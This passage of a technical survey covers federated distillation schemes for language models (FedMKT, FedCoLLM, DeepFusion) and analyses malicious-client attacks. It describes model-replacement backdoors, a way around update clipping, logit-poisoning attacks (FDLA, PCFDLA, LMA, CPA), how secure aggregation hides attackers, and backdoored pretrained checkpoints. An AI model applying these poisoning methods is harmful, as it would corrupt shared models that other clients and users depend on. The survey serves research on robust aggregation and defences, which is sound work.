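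Without the term for clients that disagree with the consensus, Fed-ET's accuracy fell to 31.7% on CIFAR-100 and 72.1% on Sent140, no better than FedDF. Weighting by confidence therefore seems to have contributed little on these two tasks. Most of the gain came from the disagreeing clients, so a robust rule that discarded outliers might remove that gain.

### What changes when the models produce text

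A classifier returns one score per class. A language model works through a text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and at each position returns a score for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. LLaMA2 has 32,000 of them. Distillation then compares two distributions at each of the $n$ positions in a text $x$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\big\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

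Here $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the student's, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Both models are given the transfer text rather than their own output, so the student learns how the teacher would continue these particular texts.

Sending predictions no longer saves communication once clients use adapters, which removes one of the main reasons for doing it. For 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, a full set of LLaMA2 logits is 16 billion numbers, over twice as many as the model has parameters. *FedMKT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to 8 million by keeping only the logits of the 16 most likely tokens at each position. That is far less than the 1.3 billion parameters of one of its client models, but more than twice the 3.15 million parameters of an adapter for the same model, even without counting the numbers that identify the 16 tokens. The remaining reasons to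 send predictions are that clients can use different models and keep them private.

The transfer set is also different for language models. It consists of prompts, such as exam questions, whereas FedDF used unlabelled photographs from another domain. In the experiments below, the prompts came from the same datasets as the clients' private examples and usually included the correct answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Continual Learning of Server Models in Model-Heterogeneous Federated learning*, object that FedGEMS, Fed-ET and FedMKT all depend on public data close to the task, which privacy rules often make unavailable. Their own method generates the transfer set with a pretrained image model.

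### FedMKT

FedMKT is a prediction-only scheme in which small and large language models teach each other. The server and the clients share a public dataset with reference answers, and all of them train only adapters. A round has six steps:

1. Each client trains its adapter on its private data.
2. The client runs its model on the public texts. For each text it records the loss against the reference answer and the highest logits at each position, and sends both to the server.
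3. The server converts the clients' logits to the vocabulary of its own model.
4. For each text, the server finds the client with the lowest loss. It keeps that client's logits only if the loss is also lower than the large model's.
5. The server trains the large model's adapter on the reference answers and the logits it has kept.
6. The server sends the large model's losses and logits to the clients, which convert them, select from them and train on them in the same way.

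The third step, token alignment, is necessary because language models divide text differently. Fan and colleagues give the example "we utilize the dynamic programming approach to align tokens". LLaMA2 splits this into ten tokens, and Bloom, another open language model, splits it into nine:

| LLaMA2 | Bloom | Match |
|---|---|---|
| we | we | Exact |
| util, ize | utilize | Two tokens to one |
| the | the | Exact |
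| dynamic | dynamic | Exact |
| programming | programming | Exact |
| approach | approach | Exact |
| to | to | Exact |
| align | align | Exact |
| tokens | tokens | Exact |

An algorithm finds the best alignment of the two token sequences, but the logits at each aligned position still refer to different vocabularies. A mapping table therefore pairs each token in one vocabulary with the token in the other that has the smallest edit distance from it, meaning the fewest characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

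As an invented example, suppose LLaMA2 is the teacher, and its highest logits at the position of "programming" are 6 for "programming", 4 for "program" and 3 for the fragment "programm". As probabilities, these are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Suppose also that Bloom's vocabulary contains the two words but not the fragment. The table pairs the fragment with "program", which is one letter away. Because "program" already has a logit and the procedure never overwrites one, it drops the fragment's logit. If all other tokens count as impossible, the target for the Bloom student is 0.88 for "programming" and 0.12 for "program".

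The table pairs "utilize" with "util", so the student gets the logits from the position of "util". If a token has no unique match, the target assigns a probability of 1 to the token in the text and contains no information from the teacher. Spelling is also an unreliable guide to meaning, since "util" is three letters away from "utilize" but only one from "until".

The fourth step selects teachers by a loss that each client computes and reports itself, so a dishonest client could report a falsely low loss to be selected. Even honest losses are hard to compare when models split text into different tokens. If Bloom and LLaMA2 both give the word "utilize" a probability of 0.25, each has a total loss of 1.39 on the word. But Bloom treats the word as one token and LLaMA2 splits it into two, so LLaMA2's average loss per token is only 0.69. If clients report this average, as is usual, the LLaMA2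 client looks better even though both models predict the word equally well.

Fan and colleagues tested FedMKT with LLaMA2-7B on the server and a different model on each of four clients: GPT-2-xlarge (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-1.3B, Bloom-1.1B and a 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA2. They divided the training data for each task into five equal parts, one public and one for each client. The next table shows how the server's model did. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text. The "best client" column shows the strongest client model after training on its private data alone, and "pooled data" means LLaMA2-7B trained on all five parts.

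| Task | LLaMA2-7B, no training | Best client | LLaMA2-7B, FedMKT | LLaMA2-7B, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 63.2 | 65.7 | 82.3 | 85.9 |
| WiC (word meaning in context) | 50.3 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 70.1 | 74.1 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.5 | 58.6 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.3 | 60.4 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
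| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 40.0 | 28.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| S-NI (following instructions) | 12.0 | 33.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| DialogSum (summaries) | 8.5 | 22.3 | 24.2 | 27.7 |

On most tasks, the large model did almost as well as it would have if trained on everyone's data. The table also shows that on six of the eight tasks, at least one small model trained on the task beat the large model without that training, so the large model had something to learn. On the two sets of science questions, even the best small model was far behind. A weaker small model can still teach the large one in cases where the small model is right and the large one is wrong, and the selection step is designed to find those cases.

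The clients' contribution is less clear because the comparison lacks a baseline that was informative for FedGEMS, the large model trained on the public fifth alone. The reference answers had a weight of 0.9 in the server's loss, and the clients' logits had a weight of 0.1. On ARC-Easy, the large model gained seven points although it started nine points ahead of its best teacher, which suggests that the reference answers were the main cause. A test with a single OPT-1.3B client also suggests this. The server's model reached 71.0% on CommonsenseQA, 74.8% on ARC-Easy and 45.8% on ARC-Challenge in that test. Using all four clients changed these results by about a point and lowered the ARC-Challenge score.

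The small models also gained a few points, with their accuracy range on RTE rising from 55.6–65.7% to 58.8–70.4%. In the single-client test on CommonsenseQA, OPT-1.3B reached 58.6% alone, 59.1% with a large model that did not learn, and 60.7% with one that did. Fan and colleagues did not test clients that send bad data, and they name detecting such clients as an open problem.

### FedCoLLM

FedCoLLM, by Fan, Kang and colleagues, returns to a hybrid scheme. All clients have the same small language model, and the server has a copy of it next to its large one. Each round, the clients train adapters for the small model and upload them. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the average adapter without seeing any single one. The server puts this average into its copy of the small model and then trains both models on an auxiliary dataset with reference answers:

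$$L_{\text{large}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{large}, \text{small}), \qquad L_{\text{small}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{small}, \text{large})$$

Each model learns from the answers and from the other model's predictions. The server then sends the small model's adapter back to the clients for the next round.

FedMKT keeps the clients separate until the server has chosen a teacher for each text. FedCoLLM averages the clients' small models first, so the large model has only one teacher and the server cannot select among clients. Client parameters directly affect the averaged small model, but they affect the large model only through the small model's predictions on the auxiliary texts.

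Averaging adapters also introduces an error, because the server averages the matrices $B$ and $A$ separately but the model uses their product. If one client has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ and another has $B = 3$ and $A = 3$, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging the matrices first gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. The error is small as long as the clients' adapters stay close to each other.

Fan and colleagues tested three pairs of models with four clients each. In every pair, the large and the small model came from the same family, which avoids the problem of aligning different vocabularies. These are the accuracies of the large models in per cent:

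| Server and client models | Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large and Small | None | 36.3 | 19.4 | 21.7 | 53.2 |
| | FedCoLLM | 53.5 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 59.5 |
| | Pooled data | 54.7 | 28.2 | 28.8 | 59.5 |
| OPT-6.7B and 1.3B | None | 48.7 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 65.6 |
| | FedCoLLM | 68.1 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 69.3 |
| | Pooled data | 68.6 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 70.2 |
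| LLaMA2-7B and 1.3B | None | 39.5 | 31.8 | 40.0 | 69.3 |
| | FedCoLLM | 67.1 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 75.2 |
| | Pooled data | 69.0 | 39.8 | 49.0 | 76.8 |

The small models beat federated averaging in every test, but usually by a small margin. The largest gains were 2.8 points on OpenBookQA and 2.2 on CommonsenseQA, while OPT-1.3B gained only 0.04 on ARC-Easy. As with FedMKT, there is no baseline in which the large model learns from the auxiliary data without any clients.

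When FedMKT's four clients all had the same LLaMA2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, its server model reached 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, 46.2% on ARC-Challenge and 74.9% on ARC-Easy. Averaging the adapters first gave similar results, so choosing a teacher for each text had no clear advantage, at least with honest clients and randomly divided data.

### DeepFusion

The most recent of these methods has the largest student. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPFUSION*, distil the language models of many devices into a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains several parallel subnetworks, the experts, and a gate that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

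$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i\, y_i(x)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the gate assigns to expert $i$. The model can have a great many parameters without using all of them on every token, but a phone would still have to store them all. DeepFusion builds one as follows:

1. Each device trains a language model of its own choice on its private data. It uploads the whole model once, with a short numerical summary of the data.
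2. The server sorts the models into as many groups as there are experts, putting models of the same type with similar data together. It averages the parameters within each group.
3. The server distils each group's average into a separate larger model, using public text.
4. It assembles the mixture. Each expert takes over the corresponding layers of one of the larger models, and the remaining layers start from the average of all of them.
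5. It freezes the experts and trains the other layers, including the gate, on public data.

Step 3 has the same difficulty that FedFD addressed for image classifiers. Li and colleagues argue that matching a small language model to a large one layer by layer makes little sense, because the small model captures the overall meaning of a text only in its last layers, while the large one does so from the start. They add an attention module that learns to combine features from all stages of the student into features comparable to the teacher's at each stage. The training loss has three parts: predicting the public text, matching the teacher's features and matching its predictions.

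The experiments used two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE with 14.3 billion parameters and DeepSeek-MoE with 16 billion. The Qwen model answered multiple-choice medical questions in six languages, and its teachers were GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). The DeepSeek model wrote answers to financial questions, and its teachers were TinyLlama, OLMo-1.2B and Bloom-1.1B. Between 16 and 128 devices took part.

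The baselines were FedJETS, in which each device trains a cut-down version of the mixture itself; FedMKT; and OFA-KD, which distills by converting the student's intermediate features into predictions and comparing those with the teacher's. The figures are for 128 devices. Accuracy is the percentage of output tokens that match the reference, and lower log-perplexity is better.

| Method | Medical, accuracy | Medical, log-perplexity | Financial, accuracy | Financial, log-perplexity |
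|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedJETS | 92.41 | 0.157 | 28.64 | 4.001 |
| FedMKT | 92.38 | 0.155 | 28.93 | 4.003 |
| OFA-KD | 92.55 | 0.149 | 28.95 | 4.033 |
| DeepFusion | 92.45 | 0.149 | 29.22 | 3.972 |

The differences are small. On the financial questions, DeepFusion had the lowest perplexity at every number of devices, but it never beat the best baseline's accuracy by more than 0.3 points. On the medical questions, OFA-KD's perplexity was never higher than DeepFusion's. Li and colleagues attribute DeepFusion's advantage on the financial questions to feature transfer, which they expect to matter more for free-form answers. They may be right, but they give no figures for the variation between runs.

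The practical gains are more convincing. FedJETS needed 3.3 to 9.3 times as much memory on each device as DeepFusion, and DeepFusion reduced communication by up to 71%. DeepFusion also came close to a mixture trained on the pooled data. Again, there is no result for a mixture trained on the public data alone, so it is unknown how much the devices' training contributed.

The two mixture-of-experts models are the largest students in any of these experiments. The largest student of any other kind was LLaMA2-7B, and the largest teacher was GPT-2-xlarge, with 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2 as the reason for their work. Those models have about 235 billion parameters, roughly 15 times as many as the larger of the two they trained.

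## What a malicious client controls under averaging and under distillation

Whether the server combines parameters, logits or probabilities largely determines how much damage one dishonest client can do. Under plain parameter averaging, a single client can set the shared model to any parameters it chooses.

### Model replacement

Suppose the server takes the unweighted mean of the parameters from $N$ clients, and client $j$ wants the result to be a model $\tilde{w}$ of its own choosing. It sends

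$$w_j = N\tilde{w} - \sum_{i \neq j} w_i$$

The other clients' parameters cancel out, and the mean is exactly $\tilde{w}$. With ten clients, if the nine honest values for some parameter add up to 9.9 and the attacker wants a mean of 2.0, it sends 20 − 9.9 = 10.1. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) uses this formula to show that one malicious client is enough to control the mean, however many clients are honest.

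The formula requires the attacker to know what the others send. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a good guess will do. Every honest client starts from the current shared model $w_t$, and once training has nearly converged, the clients' changes to it are small and partly cancel. The attacker can therefore assume that the others send back $w_t$:

$$w_j \approx w_t + N(\tilde{w} - w_t)$$

The attacker trains a backdoored model, subtracts the shared model from it, multiplies the difference by the number of clients and adds the result to the shared model. If the shared value in the example is 1.1, the attacker again sends 1.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10.1. If the honest values then add up to 9.7 instead of 9.9, the mean is 1.98, which is close enough to the attacker's target of 2.

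When the server weights clients by dataset size, the multiplier is the total number of examples divided by the number the attacker has, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) sets out. An attacker who doesn't know the right multiplier can raise it from round to round and check whether the backdoor appears in the model the server sends back.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack with one malicious client that the server selected in a single round. The shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100% on both CIFAR-10 images and word prediction, then gradually declined. Accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Data poisoning by the same client failed to introduce the backdoor. With repeated participation, an attacker controlling 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients did as well with model replacement as an attacker controlling 20% did with data poisoning.

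*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. One difficulty is that the attack works best near convergence, and a client cannot choose when the server selects it. However, operators often keep training after convergence, which gives the attacker more chances, and one success can be enough.

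The oversized update is also easy to notice. A server can clip updates, shrinking any that are longer than a limit $M$ to length $M$. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes clipping as a defence against the unconstrained attack, and also how an attacker can get around it. An attacker that intends to multiply its update by $β$ trains the backdoored model while keeping the update shorter than $M/β$, so that the scaled update passes unclipped.

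Clipping still limits one client to moving the average by $M/N$ in a round. Averaging therefore differs most from distillation when it has no defence, which is the case Roux and colleagues analyse.

### The limit on false predictions

The distillation scheme in their analysis is prediction-only and averages class probabilities. Unlike in the prediction-only schemes described earlier, the server also sends its own model to the clients at the start of each round, and they train from it. A malicious client can return any probabilities, as long as each is between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1.

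Let $b$ be the malicious share of the clients, $\bar{y}_H$ the average prediction of the honest clients for an input, and $\bar{y}_M$ that of the malicious ones. The server's target is

$$\bar{y} = (1-b)\,\bar{y}_H + b\,\bar{y}_M$$

If honest clients' predictions for a photograph average 0.80 car, 0.15 truck and 0.05 ship, and one client in 20 is malicious and gives "ship" a probability of 1, the target becomes 0.76 car, 0.14 truck and 0.10 ship. The attacker has moved the target slightly without directly changing the server's parameters.

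The effect on training follows from the gradient. As in the earlier three-client example, the gradient with respect to the student's logits is the student's prediction $q$ minus the target. To get the gradient with respect to the parameters, the server multiplies this difference by the transpose of the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that records how much each logit changes with each parameter. The error that malicious clients cause is the difference between the gradient for the honest target and the gradient for the actual one:

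$$J^T(q - \bar{y}_H) - J^T(q - \bar{y}) = J^T(\bar{y} - \bar{y}_H) = b\,J^T(\bar{y}_M - \bar{y}_H)$$

The student's prediction cancels out. If $C$ is the most by which $J^T$ can stretch any vector, then

$$\|\text{gradient error}\| \le C\,b\,\|\bar{y}_M - \bar{y}_H\| \le \sqrt{2}\,C\,b$$

Two probability distributions can be at most the square root of 2 apart, as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are. $C$ depends on the server's current parameters and the inputs, but not on anything the clients send.

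Roux and colleagues use this bound to describe where training ends up. Suppose the server trains on targets that include the false predictions until it reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. At that point, the gradient computed on the honest clients' targets would be at most $\sqrt{2}\,C\,b$, so the model would be nearly stationary for those targets too. More training steps do not remove this error, but it shrinks to zero as the malicious share does.

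This guarantee is limited. A small gradient does not show that the model is close to the one the honest clients would have produced, because a neural network's loss is nearly flat in many places, including some where the model performs poorly. $C$ may also be large, and the bound does not translate into percentage points of accuracy. The bound covers only inputs in the transfer set, so it does not limit how the model responds to a trigger that never appears there.

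Under the target formula, malicious clients with a share $b$ of the votes who agree on a wrong class can make it the most likely class in the target whenever the honest average favours the right class over that class by less than $b/(1-b)$.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Largest gradient error | Honest lead that they can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 C | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 C | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.35 C | 0.33 |
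| 9 | 0.64 C | 0.82 |

A single malicious client can change the prediction only on inputs where the honest clients are almost undecided. Nine malicious clients can change all but very confident predictions, and Roux and colleagues also designed attacks that exploit this.

The share $b$ is a share of the weight, which equals the share of clients only if every client counts equally. Fed-ET gives confident clients more weight. If nine honest clients each predict 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 and a tenth puts everything on one class, Fed-ET's formula raises the tenth client's weight from 0.10 to 0.19. In FedMKT, a malicious client that reports the lowest loss for a text supplies all of the client knowledge for it, so $b$ is 1. (The reference answers still pull the other way.)

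The analysis rests on several assumptions:

- **I.i.d. data.** The private data and the transfer set come from the same distribution. The bound itself would hold without this, since it only involves the predictions. But when clients have seen different classes, their average is less decisive, which leaves more inputs for an attacker to tip.
- **Valid probabilities.** The server accepts only vectors of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. This is easy to check if the server sees each vector.
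- **Fixed identities.** The server knows which client sent which predictions, and malicious clients cannot change identity between rounds. The one-round bound only needs each client to have a single vote, but an attacker who can register extra phones increases $b$.
- **An honest majority.** Fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

In other respects the assumptions favour the attacker. Malicious clients may work together, and they see every honest prediction before they send their own.

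### Noise against random labels

Roux and colleagues compared the two methods on CINIC-10, a larger image dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, using 20 clients and a ResNet-18. Under federated averaging, the malicious clients sent random noise instead of parameters. Under distillation, for each transfer image, they all chose the same random class. Averaging collapsed with two malicious clients. Distillation still reached 76.9% accuracy with nine, compared with 80.2% when every client was honest. On CIFAR-10, nine malicious clients out of 20 reduced distillation's accuracy from 87.7% to 84.6%.

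The comparison confirms that plain averaging puts no limit on the damage a malicious client can do, but it makes the advantage of distillation look larger than it is, because random labels are a weak attack. Whenever the honest clients are confident, the combined prediction is still the true class. On the other images, the false labels follow no pattern the student could learn. Under averaging, by contrast, noise in the parameters destroys the network itself.

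The set-up also helped distillation recover because the server discarded its model at the start of each distillation phase and trained a new one from random weights, for 80 passes over the transfer set. Roux and colleagues did this because early training on poor labels left lasting damage, even after the labels improved. An operator could similarly reset a large pretrained model to its pretrained weights, but would have to repeat the fine-tuning every round.

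A fairer test uses the same attack against both methods. *FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) trained a small network on MNIST with 30 clients, ten of which labelled all their training images as zeros. The methods tested included FedDF. The figures are percentage error rates after 30 rounds, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Clients' data | Averaging, no attack | FedDF, no attack | Averaging, ten malicious | FedDF, ten malicious |
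|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 5.2 ± 0.1 | 5.4 ± 0.1 | 17.3 ± 3.6 | 65.2 ± 28.7 |
| Non-IID (α = 0.5) | 5.7 ± 0.1 | 5.8 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 30.7 | 76.1 ± 28.2 |
| Strongly non-IID (α = 0.1) | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 9.2 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 27.8 | 61.5 ± 31.8 |

Here distillation made the problem worse on IID data and did not clearly help on the other data, where results varied greatly between runs. FedDF does not meet the bound's conditions because its clients send parameters. It also averages logits, which Sturluson and colleagues identify as a weakness because a single attacker with confident predictions can shift the average a long way.

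### Logits against probabilities

In an example with ten clients and three classes, nine honest clients compute the logits (2, 0, 0) for an input, and one attacker sends (0, 0, 100). The following figures are calculated from the formulas, not from an experiment.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client's probabilities | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Average of the logits | 1.8 | 0 | 10 |
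| Target from averaged logits | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.9997 |
| Target from averaged probabilities | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With averaged logits, one malicious client in ten almost completely determines the target. The honest clients' class stays at about 0.71 if probabilities are averaged instead, and the attacker's rises only from 0.11 to 0.20. Under logit averaging, any logit above 18, not just one as extreme as 100, is enough to make the attacker's class the most likely. Under probability averaging, the attacker can add at most 0.1 to the class's probability, however large the logit.

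Averaged logits have the same flaw as averaged parameters. An attacker who knows the other clients' logits can use the model replacement formula to set the average for each input to any value. Because FedDF applies the softmax after averaging, its target is still a valid set of probabilities, and the resulting gradient error is at most $\sqrt{2}\,C$. But this bound no longer includes the factor $b$, so one client may do as much damage as if every client were malicious. In FedMD, participants train to match the averaged logits directly, so even the target is unbounded.

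A FedDF client sends a model instead of logits, but it can still easily scale up the logits that model produces. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 50 makes every logit 50 times as large without changing which class the model ranks highest.

Sturluson and colleagues also ran FedBE, which averages probabilities, in the test with ten mislabelling clients. Its error rate was 30.4% on IID data, compared with 65.2% for FedDF, and stayed between 29% and 34% on non-IID data. Taking the median of the clients' logits for each class, instead of the mean, reduced FedDF's error to 8.3% on IID data. These results are consistent with the calculation but don't test it in isolation, because the attackers did not inflate their logits and FedBE differs from FedDF in other ways, including how it builds its ensemble of teachers.

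Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, tested an attack in which malicious clients rearrange their logits so that the least likely class gets the highest one, then multiply the whole vector by a factor above 1. On MNIST, with 30% of clients malicious, the attack substantially lowered accuracy in FedMD and DS-FL. FedDF resisted best, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its use of the softmax and its distillation on the server.

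This conflicts with FedDF's poor performance in the *FedRAD* test, but the attacks were different. Clients that mislabel their training data also damage the parameters that FedDF's student starts from, whereas an attack on logits alone does not change those parameters. Yu and colleagues combined rearranging with inflating, so their results do not show how much the size of the logits contributed.

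For classifiers, averaging probabilities instead of logits is safer and loses little accuracy. Without malicious clients, FedBE had the same error rate as FedDF on IID data (5.4%) and a somewhat higher one on strongly non-IID data (11.7% against 9.2%). If clients send logits, the server can apply the softmax to each vector before averaging. Requiring clients to send probabilities also rules out some attacks in their original form. In *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients upload a preset value $S$ for one wrong class and $-S$ for all the others, which a server that expects probabilities would reject. An attacker could still send a probability of 1 for the wrong class, but this would count as only one vote in the average.

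### Four points of entry

An attacker can influence the server's model through client parameters, client predictions, the transfer set, or the model the server starts from. The last two routes don't require controlling any client. The next table shows which of these routes each scheme exposes.

| Scheme | Client parameters | Client predictions | Transfer set | Server's pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
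| Federated averaging | Yes | No | None | If it starts from one |
| FedDF | Yes | Through uploaded models | Yes | If it starts from one |
| FedMD | No | Yes | Yes, with labels | No server model |
| FedGEMS | No | Yes | Yes, with labels | If it starts from one |
| Fed-ET | Yes | Through uploaded models | Yes | If it starts from one |
| FedMKT | No | Yes, with self-reported losses | Yes, with answers | Yes |
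| FedCoLLM | Yes, for the small model | Through the averaged small model | Yes, with answers | Yes |

Hybrid schemes are the most exposed. Roux and colleagues note that clients in FedDF and FedRAD can disrupt training through both their parameters and their predictions. Another test by Sturluson and colleagues shows why protecting only one of these may not help. Ten of 30 clients added heavy noise to their parameters, and FedDF's error rate rose to 90%, no better than guessing. Using the median of the logits reduced it only to 81%, because the student still started from an average of parameters that included the noisy ones. When the server also gave suspicious models less weight in that average, the error fell to 5.4%.

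Model replacement also works on the averaged block of final layers that Fed-ET's server copies into its student. In DeepFusion, the server averages the devices' models within groups, so an attacker only has to outweigh the other members of its group.

An attacker under averaging can do everything an attacker under distillation can, because it can train its own model on false predictions and upload the result. It can also target individual parameters of the server's model, which a client that sends only predictions cannot do.

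The transfer set matters more when it comes with labels or answers, because the server trains on these directly and honest clients' contributions don't dilute them. FedMKT gives the public answers nine times the weight of the clients' logits, so someone who could tamper with the answers would have more influence than all the clients together. Unlabelled inputs give an attacker less control, but whoever supplies them still chooses the inputs on which the student imitates its teachers. The supplier may be a website, the clients or a compromised data generator.

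A pretrained model may contain a backdoor before federated training begins, and training only a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. Limits on client influence do not address this, because the backdoor did not come from a client. This problem rarely arises for small classifiers that servers train from random weights, but large language models nearly always start from a checkpoint, often from another organisation.

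### What secure aggregation hides

Nearly every way of limiting a client's influence requires the server to see what that client sent. Secure aggregation deliberately prevents this by revealing only the sum of the clients' contributions. In a common version, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on the number 40, they send 43 and −35. The server learns that the sum is 8 but not who contributed what.

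Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. This protects honest clients, whose parameters can reveal their training data, but it also protects malicious ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it makes model replacement easier, since the server can neither spot an oversized update nor trace it to its sender. They also doubt that screening would work reliably even without secure aggregation, because honest models vary widely and an attacker can add a penalty to its training loss that keeps its model within their range.

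Applying secure aggregation to predictions instead would undermine the bound, which depends on every client sending valid probabilities. In the ten-client example, the nine honest predictions add up to (7.08, 0.96, 0.96). An attacker who sends (−7.08, −0.96, 9.04) makes the total (0, 0, 10), the same as if all ten clients had given the third class a probability of 1. The server sees only the sum, so it cannot detect the negative numbers. Cryptographic proofs that each contribution is within the permitted range would restore the bound but add overhead.

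FedCoLLM combines its clients' adapters by secure aggregation before it distils. A malicious client can therefore scale its own adapter to replace the average, just as under federated averaging, and the server returns the result to every client as the new small model. The large model never receives client parameters, but the small model is its only teacher, so once an attacker has replaced that teacher, there are no separate outputs from honest clients to offset the attacker's.

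FedMKT avoids this by keeping the clients' outputs separate, which also allows its server to compare them. But this weakens privacy, because a server that sees one client's logits round after round can distil a copy of that client's private model. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* that this works even when the public data are unrelated to the private data.

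## Lowering accuracy with false predictions, and aggregation that resists it

When a server averages probabilities, each malicious client has the same weight as any other client on every input in the transfer set. The random labels in Roux and colleagues' comparison wasted most of that influence. Attackers do more damage by choosing the wrong class deliberately. The server can respond by giving suspicious predictions less weight than a plain average does.

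### Early attacks on logits

The first attacks designed for distillation rearranged a client's scores. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) introduced FDLA (federated distillation logits attack), in which a malicious client gives its most likely class the lowest of its scores and moves every other class up one rank. Scores of 0.7 for truck, 0.2 for car and 0.1 for ship become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Tang, Wu and colleagues tested FDLA on 50 clients that learned from one another's outputs without a server model. With 30% of the clients malicious, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.5% to 39.6% in one of the two schemes they tried.

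That average includes the attackers' own models. If the honest clients had stayed at 52.5% and the attackers' models had dropped to the 10% expected from guessing, the average would have been 39.8%, so the attack may have barely harmed the honest clients. The same calculation for the test on house numbers gives 58.1%, compared with a measured 58.2%.

When Tang and colleagues later introduced PCFDLA, the peak-controlled version of the attack, they measured honest clients' accuracy separately. Under FDLA, honest clients reached 57.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 56.1% without an attack. The attackers' models did not lose accuracy in this test either, which conflicts with the earlier results. PCFDLA lowered honest clients' accuracy to 41.2%. It assigns a large preset value to the wrong class that the attacker's model scores highest. The attacker keeps training its own model on correct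 outputs so that it can identify this class. The damage grew with the preset value.

In the attack by Yu and colleagues, the attacker chooses in advance how to rearrange the logits for each class. It trains a classifier on public data, averages the logits for each class, and searches for an order that mixes likely and unlikely classes as thoroughly as possible. As a defence, Yu and colleagues group the clients' average logits by similarity and treat the largest group as honest. Each client's weight then depends on the angle between its logits and that group's average. The angle reveals rearranged logits but doesn't depend on their size, so an attacker could still inflate logits that point in roughly the right direction.

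### The loss maximisation and class prior attacks

Roux and colleagues designed two attacks for servers that average probabilities, where malicious clients cannot inflate their scores. In both attacks, all malicious clients assign probability 1 to the same wrong class. The attacks differ in how they choose this class.

The loss maximisation attack (LMA) tries to make the server's target as bad a substitute as possible for the honest average. If $y$ is the honest average, $x$ the malicious clients' prediction and $b$ their share of the clients, they solve

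$$\max_x \; -\sum_i y_i \ln\big((1-b)\,y_i + b\,x_i\big)$$

This loss is convex in $x$, so it has a maximum at a corner of the set of valid predictions, where one class has all the probability. Any vote by the malicious clients adds probability to some class, and this reduces the loss by an amount that depends on the class $j$ they choose:

$$y_j \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{b}{(1-b)\,y_j}\right)$$

The reduction is smallest when $y_j$ is smallest. The malicious clients therefore vote for the class that the honest clients consider least likely.

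The class prior attack (CPA) uses general knowledge about which classes resemble each other. The attacker runs a pretrained model on the transfer set $D$ and computes the covariance of its predictions $p(x)$ around their mean $\bar{p}$:

$$C = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big(p(x) - \bar{p}\big)\big(p(x) - \bar{p}\big)^T$$

If the model tends to give cars some probability whenever it gives trucks some, the entry for cars and trucks is relatively high. The malicious clients look up the class that the honest clients favour and vote for the class whose entry with it is lowest.

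Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious and the transfer set includes a photograph of a truck parked on a quay. Because of the water in the photograph, some honest clients' models assign some probability to "ship".

| | Truck | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Target under LMA | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Target under CPA | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

Under LMA the malicious clients vote for "car", the least likely class for this photograph. Under CPA they vote for "ship", because trucks generally look less like ships than like cars. The loss is 1.26 with "car" and 1.17 with "ship", so LMA does more damage to this one target.

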